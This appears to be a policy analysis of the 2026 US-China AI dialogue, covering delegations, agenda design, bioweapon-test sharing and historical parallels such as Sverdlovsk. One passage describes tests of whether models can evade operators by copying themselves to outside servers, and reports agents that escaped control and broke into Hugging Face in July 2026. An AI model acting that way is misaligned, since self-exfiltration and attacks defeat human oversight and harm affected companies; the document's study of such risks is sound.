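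Asia Society's analysts disagree about the Americans. They say that generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council ran the channel, and that technical expertise was "sorely lacking". Neither summary settles this, because neither names anyone below the leaders. But the Chinese delegation included the agency that regulates AI models in China, so it was not made up only of diplomats. The leaders' jobs are better evidence of a mismatch, since Center and Chhabra worked on technology while Yang worked on relations with America.

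The mismatch probably made the discussion worse, but it doesn't explain the lack of a joint statement, which the Americans had decided against before they left Washington. The mismatch may help explain why nothing followed. Asia Society argues that the channel lapsed after the 2024 election mainly because no institution with technical capacity and authority backed it. But according to Geopolitechs, the new administration was lukewarm about safety talks and more interested in chips, so a channel backed by a better-staffed office might have lapsed too.

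### The surprise attack conference of 1958

An earlier conference in Geneva had failed more completely in the same way. On 10 November 1958, experts from five Western and five Soviet-bloc countries met there to study how to prevent a surprise attack. William Foster, a former US deputy secretary of defense, led the American team, which included the scientists George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner. The team came to discuss bombers, missiles and ground forces, and how inspectors or aircraft might detect preparations for an attack.

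Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, led the other side and had come to discuss Europe. The Soviet delegation offered observation posts at ports, railway junctions and main roads, along with aerial photography over part of the continent. But it tied these measures to cutting foreign troops in Europe by a third and keeping nuclear weapons out of both German states. The Western experts had no authority to discuss either condition. The two sides never agreed on an agenda, and they adjourned on 18 December and did not meet again.

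Kuznetsov had reasons for his position beyond obstruction. One of the Soviet Union's military advantages was that it kept the locations of its forces secret, and inspection alone would have given much of that away for little in return. Moscow had also written before the conference that it wanted measures against surprise attack considered together with steps towards disarmament. The Western governments knew this and sent a technical team anyway, perhaps hoping that the engineers could make progress while the politicians disagreed.

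The nuclear test experts who had met in the same city that summer did produce a joint report. The governments were the same and trusted each other no more, but those experts had an agreed question: how to detect violations of a test ban. The comparison is imperfect, because test detection is a narrower problem and leaders on both sides had political reasons to want an answer. Still, it suggests that governments should compare their written aims before they pick delegates, and that if one side's letter sets a political condition, the other should either send someone who can discuss it or postpone the meeting.

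### The 2026 dialogue, from Beijing to Shenzhen

After the May 2026 summit, Beijing and Washington gave different accounts of what their presidents had agreed. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices. President Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that competitors would find it hard to agree on them.

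Over the summer, officials expected to hold a meeting devoted to AI in mid-September, according to a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times. Washington wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and distillation, and had suggested that AI laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial AI dialogue, was gauging Chinese reactions to American proposals. Reuters' sources named He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade with the United States, and the more senior Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates technology policy, as possible leaders of the Chinese delegation. A Treasury spokesperson said no meeting was planned.

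The 20 September meeting was a trade round with AI on the agenda. Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met He and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang for about eight hours at the New York headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. They also had to discuss tariffs, investment and an expiring trade truce. The reports name only finance and trade officials. Engineers may have attended without publicity, but they would have had little time to speak with so many subjects to cover.

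The two governments described the New York meeting differently. Bessent said that they had agreed to set up a dialogue and that the Americans had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of security incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) mentioned AI in only one sentence, at the end. Four days later, Global Times reported, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said that the two sides had already held their first AI dialogue, under the trade consultation mechanism. The difference matters because a quarrel over tariffs could stop the dialogue if it belongs to the trade talks, and the presidents extended the trade truce by only two months.

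The Washington summit that week produced the closest thing to an agreed mandate. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue separately from the trade consultations and gives its purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses almost the same words, so officials had evidently coordinated the text. It defines the dialogue as an exchange but does not specify who will lead it or which risks it will cover.

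The US and Chinese accounts differ over what to call AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence". The name itself does little harm, but the White House reported agreement on a word that Beijing still doesn't use, so readers should be careful with one-sided reports about weapons.

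Trump and Xi also described the purpose differently. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the day after Xi's visit, Trump ruled out slowing down and said, "I'm not looking to open it up". An American engineer who wants to explain a test to Chinese colleagues would have reason to ask whether that remark forbids it.

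The dialogue was still mostly a plan on 10 November. In his speech that day, Bessent said only that the two countries "expect to exchange" testing practices, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a CNBC interview the next day, Bessent gave two versions of their understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and the other was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a defence system that fires automatically at an incoming missile, but the second probably would not. No published text makes clear which one the presidents meant.

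The Chinese account does not confirm Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi spoke of preventing AI security risks and keeping AI under human control. Xi had said much the same in Washington in September, without mentioning the military. Bessent may be describing a real understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish. For now, though, his claim is one government's report of a conversation, and is weaker than the November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which the White House published.

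It is unclear whether a separate technical round took place in November. The White House had promised the next exchange "by November", and the Chinese list scheduled it for November. CBS News described the exchange as a dialogue specifically on AI, but The Korea Times took it to mean the presidents' meeting. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a public discussion for 23 November on how the governments were moving forward, but this does not show that their experts had met. Neither government has published a list of delegates for such a round. If the Shenzhen meeting was the promised exchange, the dialogue has so far consisted of a trade round and a summit.

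The presidents plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The September announcements list this as a future meeting but do not connect it with AI. The meeting could be useful if the presidents appointed technical leads there.

### Who can test models and who can decide

A larger delegation would not solve the whole problem, because the people who can test frontier models seldom have power over them. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, finds a related problem in China, where the people with the most experience of talking to Americans often have little power.

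| Body | What it can contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Tests models under voluntary agreements with five leading developers | Power over releases |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (US) | Tests models for nuclear dangers, using classified knowledge | A role in most other AI risks |
| National Security Agency (US) | Knows hacking and foreign threats | Freedom to talk openly, as a spy agency |
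| Treasury (US) | Has the president's confidence and leads the talks | Its own model testers, and enough staff |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Requires companies to test and register models | Experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
| National Development and Reform Commission (China) | Coordinates AI policy among ministries | Specialists in frontier model risks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (China) | Tests models for extreme risks | Authority to commit the government |
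| Foreign ministry (China) | Represents China abroad | Power over the other ministries |

CAISI ought to be the obvious American technical lead, but it was disrupted twice in 2026. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was quarrelling. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him. In June, according to press reports that Asia Society cites, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. Chinese engineers who develop a shared test with CAISI this year can't be sure that it will have the same head next year, or permission to publish the results.

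The executive order may widen the gap. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, so that agencies can test its hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. This moves testing closer to the agencies with power, which is an improvement at home. But the Americans who know the benchmark can't discuss it with a Chinese delegation, so the talks will be left to people who know less.

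China's gap is different. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has authority over AI models and is acquiring the relevant expertise, but it lacks practice in explaining its work to foreigners. Asia Society says that Beijing has no clearly empowered body for evaluating frontier risks. Sheehan's account of the regulator complicates this, because it already makes companies test and register models before launch. No American civilian agency has that much power. The tests have mostly looked for politically forbidden content, although in the past two years the regulator and the technical bodies under it have turned to cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of control. Americans may be reluctant to take advice on AI safety from an agency that also censors.

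The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, so it is a less natural partner for CAISI than it appears. Some of its members do test models, but one of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, and its presence at the talks would embarrass both sides.

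He Lifeng's role makes more sense than his trade portfolio suggests because he can reach the ministries that make AI policy. He formerly ran the National Development and Reform Commission, and Sheehan describes its current head as his protégé. Bessent has a similar advantage in Washington because Trump trusts him with the China relationship. The weakness is that neither government has publicly assigned technical leads who could work on testing between meetings and bring the two men a decision to make.

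### How ambitious the talks should be

MacCarthy and Schonander want only an exchange, in which government experts would meet regularly to share their tests, research and plans. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. They offer the 2024 nuclear statement as a model, arguing that each government already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons, so the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

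McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would go further. He wants safety agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes a crisis-management mechanism with red lines on AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats, military escalation and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for now.

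They disagree partly about what stops governments from acting. Sometimes it is ignorance. A Chinese laboratory that does not know how to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen may start testing once it learns how, whatever the Americans do. In that case, exchanging methods is enough. But a good test might take three months, and a company that waits might lose customers to a foreign rival that doesn't. Both governments might then prefer that every company wait, yet neither wants its own to wait alone. Sharing methods won't solve that problem, because each government needs the other's promise to make its companies wait and some way to check that the promise is kept.

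McGuire is right that exchange alone can't solve the second kind of problem. But the two governments could not enforce a limit based on a test until both could run the test and trust the result, so exchange is still the sensible place to start. MacCarthy and Schonander also leave room for red lines after a period of building confidence, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

Events since July have favoured part of Triolo's proposal. Ten weeks after MacCarthy and Schonander called it unrealistic, the presidents agreed to set up an incident channel, but they published no red lines with it. Trump's refusal to slow down makes McGuire's constraints look unlikely for now.

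Cai Cuihong also wants a narrow agenda, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, but hers includes crisis communication and red lines on AI in nuclear command. On those points she is closer to Triolo than to MacCarthy and Schonander. She warns that AI security should not become an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. MacCarthy and Schonander's approach would address some of that concern, since they oppose using safety talks to make China give up open-source models.

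McGuire, Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep chip controls out of any bargain. Singer explicitly rejects "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease its controls in return for Chinese precautions. Excluding the controls is reasonable if the aim is to protect technical work from a trade dispute, but it leaves Washington with little to offer if it later wants China to accept a burdensome limit. An American government that moves from technical exchange to negotiation will have to decide what it is willing to give.

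### Whether to talk at all

The leading country may gain from safety talks, although some Americans think it has nothing to gain. Trump made their argument in September: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more. If that estimate is right, Chinese models will soon have the abilities that worry Washington now, and it would be better if Chinese testers could recognise them. A government can also discuss dangers while keeping its methods for building powerful models secret. Trump's administration evidently agrees, because it set up the dialogue that same week.

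Another objection is that Beijing will use the talks to weaken export controls. The Chinese protest in Geneva shows that it will try. But it got no concession there, and the United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which is some evidence that talks need not stop Washington from acting. The sceptics still have a point about Bessent leading both the AI talks and the trade talks. He had spoken publicly of differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, then played them down after Shenzhen. An official who needs an upcoming meeting to succeed may be tempted to delay a restriction, and outsiders will rarely find out.

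Critics may also doubt whether China takes the dangers seriously enough for a technical discussion. That objection was more persuasive in 2024. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Laboratory has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's findings. Good tests at one laboratory do not show what the Chinese government would do with a bad result, but they do mean American engineers would have counterparts to talk to.

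The talks could also become a substitute for regulation at home, since a minister who has just announced a dialogue may feel less pressure to require anything of domestic companies. Sheehan expects domestic measures to matter most for now, but still favours talks because they can spread useful testing practices. The risk of substitution is greatest when a meeting has no practical task. If officials must report back on a particular test method, people at home can at least compare the report with what companies are doing.

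### A checklist for judging a delegation

Governments seldom publish full delegate lists, so outsiders often have to judge from the few names and agencies that officials announce. These are the most useful things to check:

- **Has anyone run the test under discussion?** A post with "technology" in its title is not enough. In New York, none of the officials named in reports was a model tester.
- **Can the leader get a decision?** Bessent and He can take a proposal to their presidents. A department head like Yang would have had to go through several layers.
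- **Do the specialists have counterparts?** Sheehan recommends the Cyberspace Administration for testing and the science ministry for AI's long-term direction. If CAISI's engineers find only trade officials across the table, they will end up giving a lecture.
- **Which office is in charge?** In 2024 China used its North America department. Its foreign ministry now coordinates AI through the arms control department, and Sheehan thinks that a delegation from there would be an improvement. A trade ministry in charge suggests that bargaining will follow.
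- **Who knows what the companies know?** Singer wants the US government to work closely with AI developers so that officials understand the risks and don't reveal secrets by accident. The developers have their own commercial interests, so officials should consult them before the meeting and keep the decisions for themselves.
- **Will the same people come back?** Technical trust depends on remembering what the other side said last time. If everyone below the minister changes at each round, the engineers have to start again.
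- **Who has to answer the report?** A delegation that includes someone from the office that will receive its findings is better than one that sends them to a ministry that took no part. For the 2026 dialogue, neither government has publicly named that office.

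## Choosing subjects without giving away secrets

Some safety subjects are dangerous to discuss with a rival. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes two ways technical talks can do harm. Participants can spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, which Guest and Williams call proliferation. They can also reveal, against their government's wishes, how capable their own side's systems are.

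An engineer who explains how to draw hacking skill out of a model spreads knowledge, but she can reveal capability just by mentioning that her company began testing for that skill last month, because her listeners will guess that the company's newest model has it. Listeners may also guess wrongly. If one delegation talks mostly about AI-designed pathogens, the other may conclude that the first side's models have improved at biology, when the real reason is that its leader has a background in public health. Delegates can reduce such guesswork by drawing the agenda from published work, so that the choice of subject reveals little about unpublished results.

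Some people attend partly to make these guesses. Jeannette Chu, a former American official whom Chow quoted in favour of the talks, wanted to understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit it".

Governments have sometimes deliberately revealed a capability to calm a rival, and arms control depends on such disclosures. It is unclear whether more openness speeds up a technology race. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which openness makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which it does so only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. They think national security is a stronger reason for caution than fear of a race.

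### When a safety method is also a capability

Other safety methods besides reinforcement learning from human feedback also make models more useful. Research on how models work internally often aims at safety, but Guest and Williams say it seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

Test questions on biological weapons are a harder case. Suppose a laboratory writes 200 questions to find out whether its model could help somebody make a pathogen. The questions show which steps specialists consider difficult, and the answer key contains some of the knowledge needed to complete them. A developer who wanted a dangerous model could also train it to score higher on the test.

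How testers ask questions matters as much as which questions they ask. They have to get a model's best performance, or they will underestimate how dangerous it is. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling language models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and that developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. A technique that helps testers find the limits of a model's abilities can also help other people make full use of those abilities.

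Guest and Williams therefore separate tests of offensive abilities, such as knowledge of bioweapons, from tests of whether a model could evade its operators, for example by copying itself to a server they do not control. They consider evasion tests safer to share, because it is hard to see how a rival would use a model that escapes its own operators as a weapon. That distinction is less persuasive now than it was in 2024, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped control and attacked another company in the same episode. Guest and Williams also concede that tests of whether a model can survive and copy itself might help anyone trying to build better agents.

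### Three ways to sort subjects

Guest and Williams judge possible subjects by whether people could discuss them usefully without unpublished information about technical details or capabilities. Subjects that pass include outside audits of companies, lessons from national regulation, possible international institutions, red lines, and published research on how accidents could happen. Guest and Williams also approve of some technical work that does little to make models more useful, such as anomaly detection (noticing when a system behaves unusually) and research on keeping AI systems safe when they interact with one another. Neither country can solve that second problem alone if the systems belong to companies in both.

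Guest and Williams acknowledge that their method has a drawback, since researchers would often learn more if they could describe what they had seen in unreleased models. The two also wrote for unofficial meetings, where nobody has the authority to release a secret, whereas an official delegation can decide that a particular disclosure is worth making.

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of technical work against the four risks of cooperation they identify.

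| Area of work | Everyone's models improve | Rival gains more | Secrets leak | Sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluation methods | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

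Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They are the safest subject because the drafters mostly write down what everyone already knows. Verification means developing ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. The two sides can agree in advance what an inspector will see, much as the Open Skies Treaty limited its members to certified sensors. Shared infrastructure includes software and computing clusters for joint research. A rival could use a cluster to train something harmful or hide a backdoor in the software.

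These ratings measure how dangerous a subject is and are a poor guide to whether a government would accept it. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification fairly safe, but a state that thinks it is behind may not want to declare its computing power. Protocols are politically difficult too, because governments and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for areas of agreement between the two countries. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, official standards, company white papers and papers announcing new models. They read the documents in the original languages, tagged 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, and graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate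 or weak.

The researchers found strong overlap on reliability, on telling users how a system works, on using AI to improve safety, and on consulting companies and outside experts. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and model testing, and weak on privacy. Two of them graded each subject separately and settled their differences through discussion, but the team did not formally measure how consistently its members tagged the passages.

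The age of the passages is a bigger weakness than the grading. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. Chinese policy has also changed. In 2024 the drafters of one Chinese standard added a reference to chemical and biological weapons, then removed it from a later draft. The current safety framework covers deception and escape by models, The Indian Express reported. Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that the subjects two countries agree on may not be the ones most worth discussing.

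Their most useful step is to assign subjects to different groups, so that the most sensitive subjects go to people who can get permission to discuss them. Governments would discuss tests for abilities that affect national security, and ways to keep those abilities from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would take reliability and ordinary product safety, companies would work on labelling AI-generated media, and Track Two groups would explore newer ideas such as registering powerful models.

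All three teams accept discussing procedures, but they seem to disagree about testing models for help with biological weapons. Guest and Williams would keep the technical details out of unofficial talks, and Bucknall and colleagues warn about leaks, while Siddiqui and colleagues want governments to take up such tests. They differ mostly because the first two teams asked what a rival might learn, while the third asked what both countries already care about. The dangers that both countries fear most tend to involve the most secrets, so an agenda of only low-risk subjects would leave out the main reason for meeting. It is better to divide a dangerous subject into parts than to accept or reject it whole.

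Under Scott Bessent's plan, the two governments would exchange testing practices. Sharing a written procedure for the tests would be close to sharing a protocol, the safest area in the table, but it would be much riskier for the engineers to share the test questions.

### What former negotiators think is feasible

Before the September 2026 summit, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and six people involved in Track Two work on AI safety. Each respondent rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress) and value (the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

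Both groups thought that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility, both narrowly. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, the freely available code that companies in both countries build into their products. Kimmel warns that this would require close cooperation, although a statement of principles might help. The Track Two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

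When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics led the list:

- reducing the risk that current or near-future models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors, such as terrorists
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

The former officials did not rate any of the first three topics as more likely than not to succeed. Those topics must hold their places because of their value, the Track Two group's higher ratings, or both. They also overlap, since a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen falls under all three, so their appearance together is better evidence of one shared worry than of three separate openings for talks.

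The sample is so small that if one of the seven former officials had given a topic a 4 instead of a 2, the group's average would have changed by almost 0.3 points, which could easily move a topic across the midpoint. Kimmel found the former officials through professional connections and the Track Two group through connections and referrals, so neither group is a random sample. The negotiators were all American, and their ratings are partly guesses about what Beijing would accept. Nuclear risk may also have scored well because talks on it had succeeded once. Past success is a reasonable way to judge feasibility, but it does not mean there is much left to agree on.

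The gap between the groups still matters. People who have watched China suspend talks over Taiwan have learned something that a machine-learning researcher may not know, but they may also be too pessimistic about a subject that hardly existed when they were negotiating. Their caution is most useful for deciding how much to attempt at the first meeting, while the technical group can better judge which dangers matter. Kimmel would begin with a working group on one or two subjects that starts with easy information sharing and becomes more ambitious later. He also suggests asking the public, as Washington did for its new trade board, which AI safety work will fail if the other country stays out.

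### An agenda for testing models on biological weapons

Biological weapons tests did well in Kimmel's poll but badly on leaks, so they make a good worked example. The delegations should begin with what such a test measures, because their governments have meant different things by it. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank, had put questions about hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Tests in that category check whether the model produces forbidden text. Biden's 2023 executive order was concerned with how much a model helps an attacker beyond what the internet already offers.

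A model might pass one test and fail the other. It could refuse every blunt request for a recipe and still give a patient user a great deal of help by answering questions that sound innocent. To measure that help, testers can give similar tasks to two groups of volunteers, one with the model and one with only the internet, and have specialists grade the results. The tasks can be harmless ones that require skills similar to those needed for dangerous work.

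After agreeing on the purpose, the engineers could go through the test in stages:

| Part of the test | What delegates share | What they keep at home |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A definition of meaningful help to an attacker | The pathogens and steps that worry their specialists most |
| Design | Group sizes, the comparison with the internet, rules that keep graders impartial | Questions, answer keys and graders' notes |
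| Drawing out the model's ability | How much time and effort testers should spend | The prompts and extra training that worked |
| Response to the result | What a company should do after a bad result | Scores of unreleased models and ways around their safeguards |

Each government has to clear its own material before anyone travels. On the American side, CAISI could draft the presentation. A biosecurity specialist with access to classified information would check it for dangerous knowledge, and an intelligence officer would check what the whole package reveals about American models, because details that are harmless individually can be revealing together. The Commerce Department would check it against export control law. If a method came from a company, the company should also have a say.

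With so many offices involved, some will disagree. Given the gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society describes, a senior official needs the power to settle disputes, or the most cautious office will remove everything interesting. A Chinese delegation would need a similar process. If a question in the meeting goes beyond the cleared material, delegates should offer to take it home.

Reviewers should also consider the danger of sharing too little. Guest and Williams note that telling a rival more about offensive tests might improve the sharing country's own security if the rival seems likely to cause an accident and unlikely to use the dangerous ability as a weapon. An official could reasonably apply this to a test that stops a careless company from releasing a model that terrorists could use. This judgement is difficult, and an engineer should not have to make it in an informal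 conversation.

The talks could usefully produce a short joint procedure that each side can run with its own secret questions. The two sides could try it on the same older open-weight model, which anyone can download, so that neither exposes an unreleased system. They would then compare whether the graders were consistent and whether both sides reached the same overall verdict. Different verdicts could reveal that one side's questions were too easy or its testers too inexperienced. Sharing verdicts would also reveal a little about how sensitive each side's test is, but that seems acceptable.

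A statement that AI must never help terrorists would be easier to negotiate than a joint test procedure, but it would give the engineers nothing to use. The joint procedure, however, cannot show whether either country ran the test honestly on its newest model.

### The disputed subjects

Some subjects are hard to discuss mainly because money and power are at stake. Sarah Beran, the former White House official, told KPBS that fear of "chokepoints" and of "being held back" makes AI one of the hardest subjects for the two countries to discuss. Open-weight models, distillation, access to American models and chip export controls all provoke that fear, but they should not all be treated the same way.

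**Open-weight models.** The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so anyone can download and alter it. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues for discussing such models. Researchers anywhere can inspect them, so trust matters less, and both governments regard them as good for innovation. Both would also suffer if someone used one to cause a disaster, because the public might turn against open models. Researchers have found that, on a small budget, they can push these models towards harmful uses in biology and hacking.

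Critics can reply that inspection comes too late, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Chinese delegates may also suspect that a discussion of open models is the start of a campaign to restrict them, given Bessent's remark on 20 November that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times).

The release of model weights still belongs on the agenda if the question is kept narrow. Engineers can compare how developers should test a model before release and what they should watch for afterwards. Limits on what companies may publish would have to be negotiated, and neither government seems to want that.

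American officials have reason to raise distillation because they regard it as theft and because a company that copies a model's abilities may not copy its safeguards. *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that US law enforcement officials said in September that the six Chinese firms accused of distillation had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Washington also threatened sanctions. Leaving distillation out of the talks might look like tolerating it.

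A technical meeting is a poor place to pursue an accusation. To prove it, Americans might have to explain how their companies spotted the suspicious accounts, which would teach other copiers how to avoid detection. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two governments promised not to support cyber-enabled theft of trade secrets intended to give their companies an advantage. The promise was short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A promise about "malicious" distillation would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

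The accusation should stay with law enforcement and trade officials. Engineers could still use published models from both countries to study whether a model that learns from another keeps its safeguards. That would address the safety concern without requiring anyone to admit wrongdoing.

Chinese experts might ask for access to the strongest American models, to test them or to defend Chinese networks. The request would have some merit, because a hospital in Chengdu and a hospital in Ohio may run the same open-source software. If a Chinese engineer used an American model to find and fix a flaw in that software, the fix could protect both hospitals.

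The same access would let a user look for flaws to attack, or collect answers for distillation. Bucknall and colleagues consider joint testing with direct access to a model riskier than sharing test methods, although they think a participant would be unlikely to do harm completely undetected. American companies could avoid most of the problem by running their own models on shared open-source code and sending the fixes to its maintainers. Both countries would then get the repaired software, and no Chinese agency would need an account. This would also be a modest start on one of the two topics Kimmel's negotiators thought feasible.

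**Chip export controls.** According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. That is the strongest argument for including them in the talks, since the US could offer to ease them in return for a promise that requires a sacrifice from Beijing. Refusing to discuss them may also persuade Chinese officials that Washington wants safety only on terms that preserve the American lead.

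However, a promise about safety is hard to check and easy to abandon, whereas a country that has bought advanced chips can keep them. Including the controls would also give both delegations a reason to withhold ordinary safety information until they had a deal. A small concession might not achieve much either. Trump has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a capable but second-tier chip, yet Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them. Beijing would probably want something more valuable, which would be harder to defend politically in Washington.

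Kimmel would leave export controls in the economic channels that already handle them. The advice is sensible but harder to follow than it was in 2024, because China now treats the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations. The same ministers may therefore discuss both chips and model testing. They can at least agree beforehand to continue the testing talks if the chip talks go badly.

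## Judging what experts from a closed state say

Each delegation has to decide how much of the other's account to believe, which is hardest when the other state is closed. An expert from a closed state who gives a false answer may believe it, may know the truth but not be allowed to tell it, or may have instructions to mislead, and her words could be the same in each case.

### How a false answer sounds

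Western visitors met this problem at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, when leaders of Chinese laboratories told them that the government was not pressing companies to stop publishing model weights. That same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced models and had already met large technology firms about restricting foreign access. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, suggest that the laboratories had not yet heard, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restriction was narrower than a general end to open weights. The leaders may also have known and kept quiet, and the visitors could not have told which explanation was right from the conversations alone.

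An uninformed expert is hard to doubt because he believes what he says, and even a high-ranking one may not know the truth. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, describes a letter on germ warfare that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent to Mikhail Gorbachev in May 1990. Zaikov's account was so selective that Hoffman concludes Soviet officials lied to each other and to their president, as well as to the world. Gorbachev could have misled an American in good faith by repeating parts of that letter.

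An expert who knows the answer but may not give it often talks freely until asked one particular question, then refers it to another office. Pyotr Burgasov, a Soviet deputy health minister, did this when Americans asked about the purpose of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, telling them to ask the Defence Ministry. An official who did not know the laboratory's purpose might have given the same answer.

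Silenced experts may also behave as if the official story were true. Viktor Romanenko worked in Sverdlovsk's public health service during the anthrax outbreak of 1979. Decades later he told The New York Times, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that he and his colleagues knew at once that the official explanation, tainted meat, was "utter nonsense". They still spent months seizing and testing meat. A foreign visitor watching them would have had little reason to think they doubted the explanation.

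An expert with orders to mislead may be the best prepared of all, with case numbers, photographs and an answer to each objection. An honest expert would bring these too, so delegates learn little from how well prepared an expert is. They learn more by asking for something hard to fake, such as original records or a chance to take their own measurements. If the expert refuses, they should put the request to someone with the power to grant it before drawing a conclusion, because an honest expert may not control the records.

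### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax a few kilometres from a military microbiology laboratory called Compound 19. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, and people can catch it by touching infected animals, eating their meat or inhaling the bacteria's spores, which armies have studied as a weapon. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which forbade making such weapons, so the cause of the deaths could indicate whether it was breaking the treaty.

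Rumours reached the West in early 1980. American analysts went back to their satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, according to the National Security Archive. In March the US embassy asked Moscow for an explanation, and Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from sick animals. Before they replied, White House leaks had led to public accusations that Moscow had broken the treaty.

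Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, spent six years trying to arrange a meeting between American and Soviet specialists. In August 1986 he met four Soviet physicians in Moscow who had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In April 1988 Burgasov and two colleagues came to the United States and spoke to more than 200 doctors, scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

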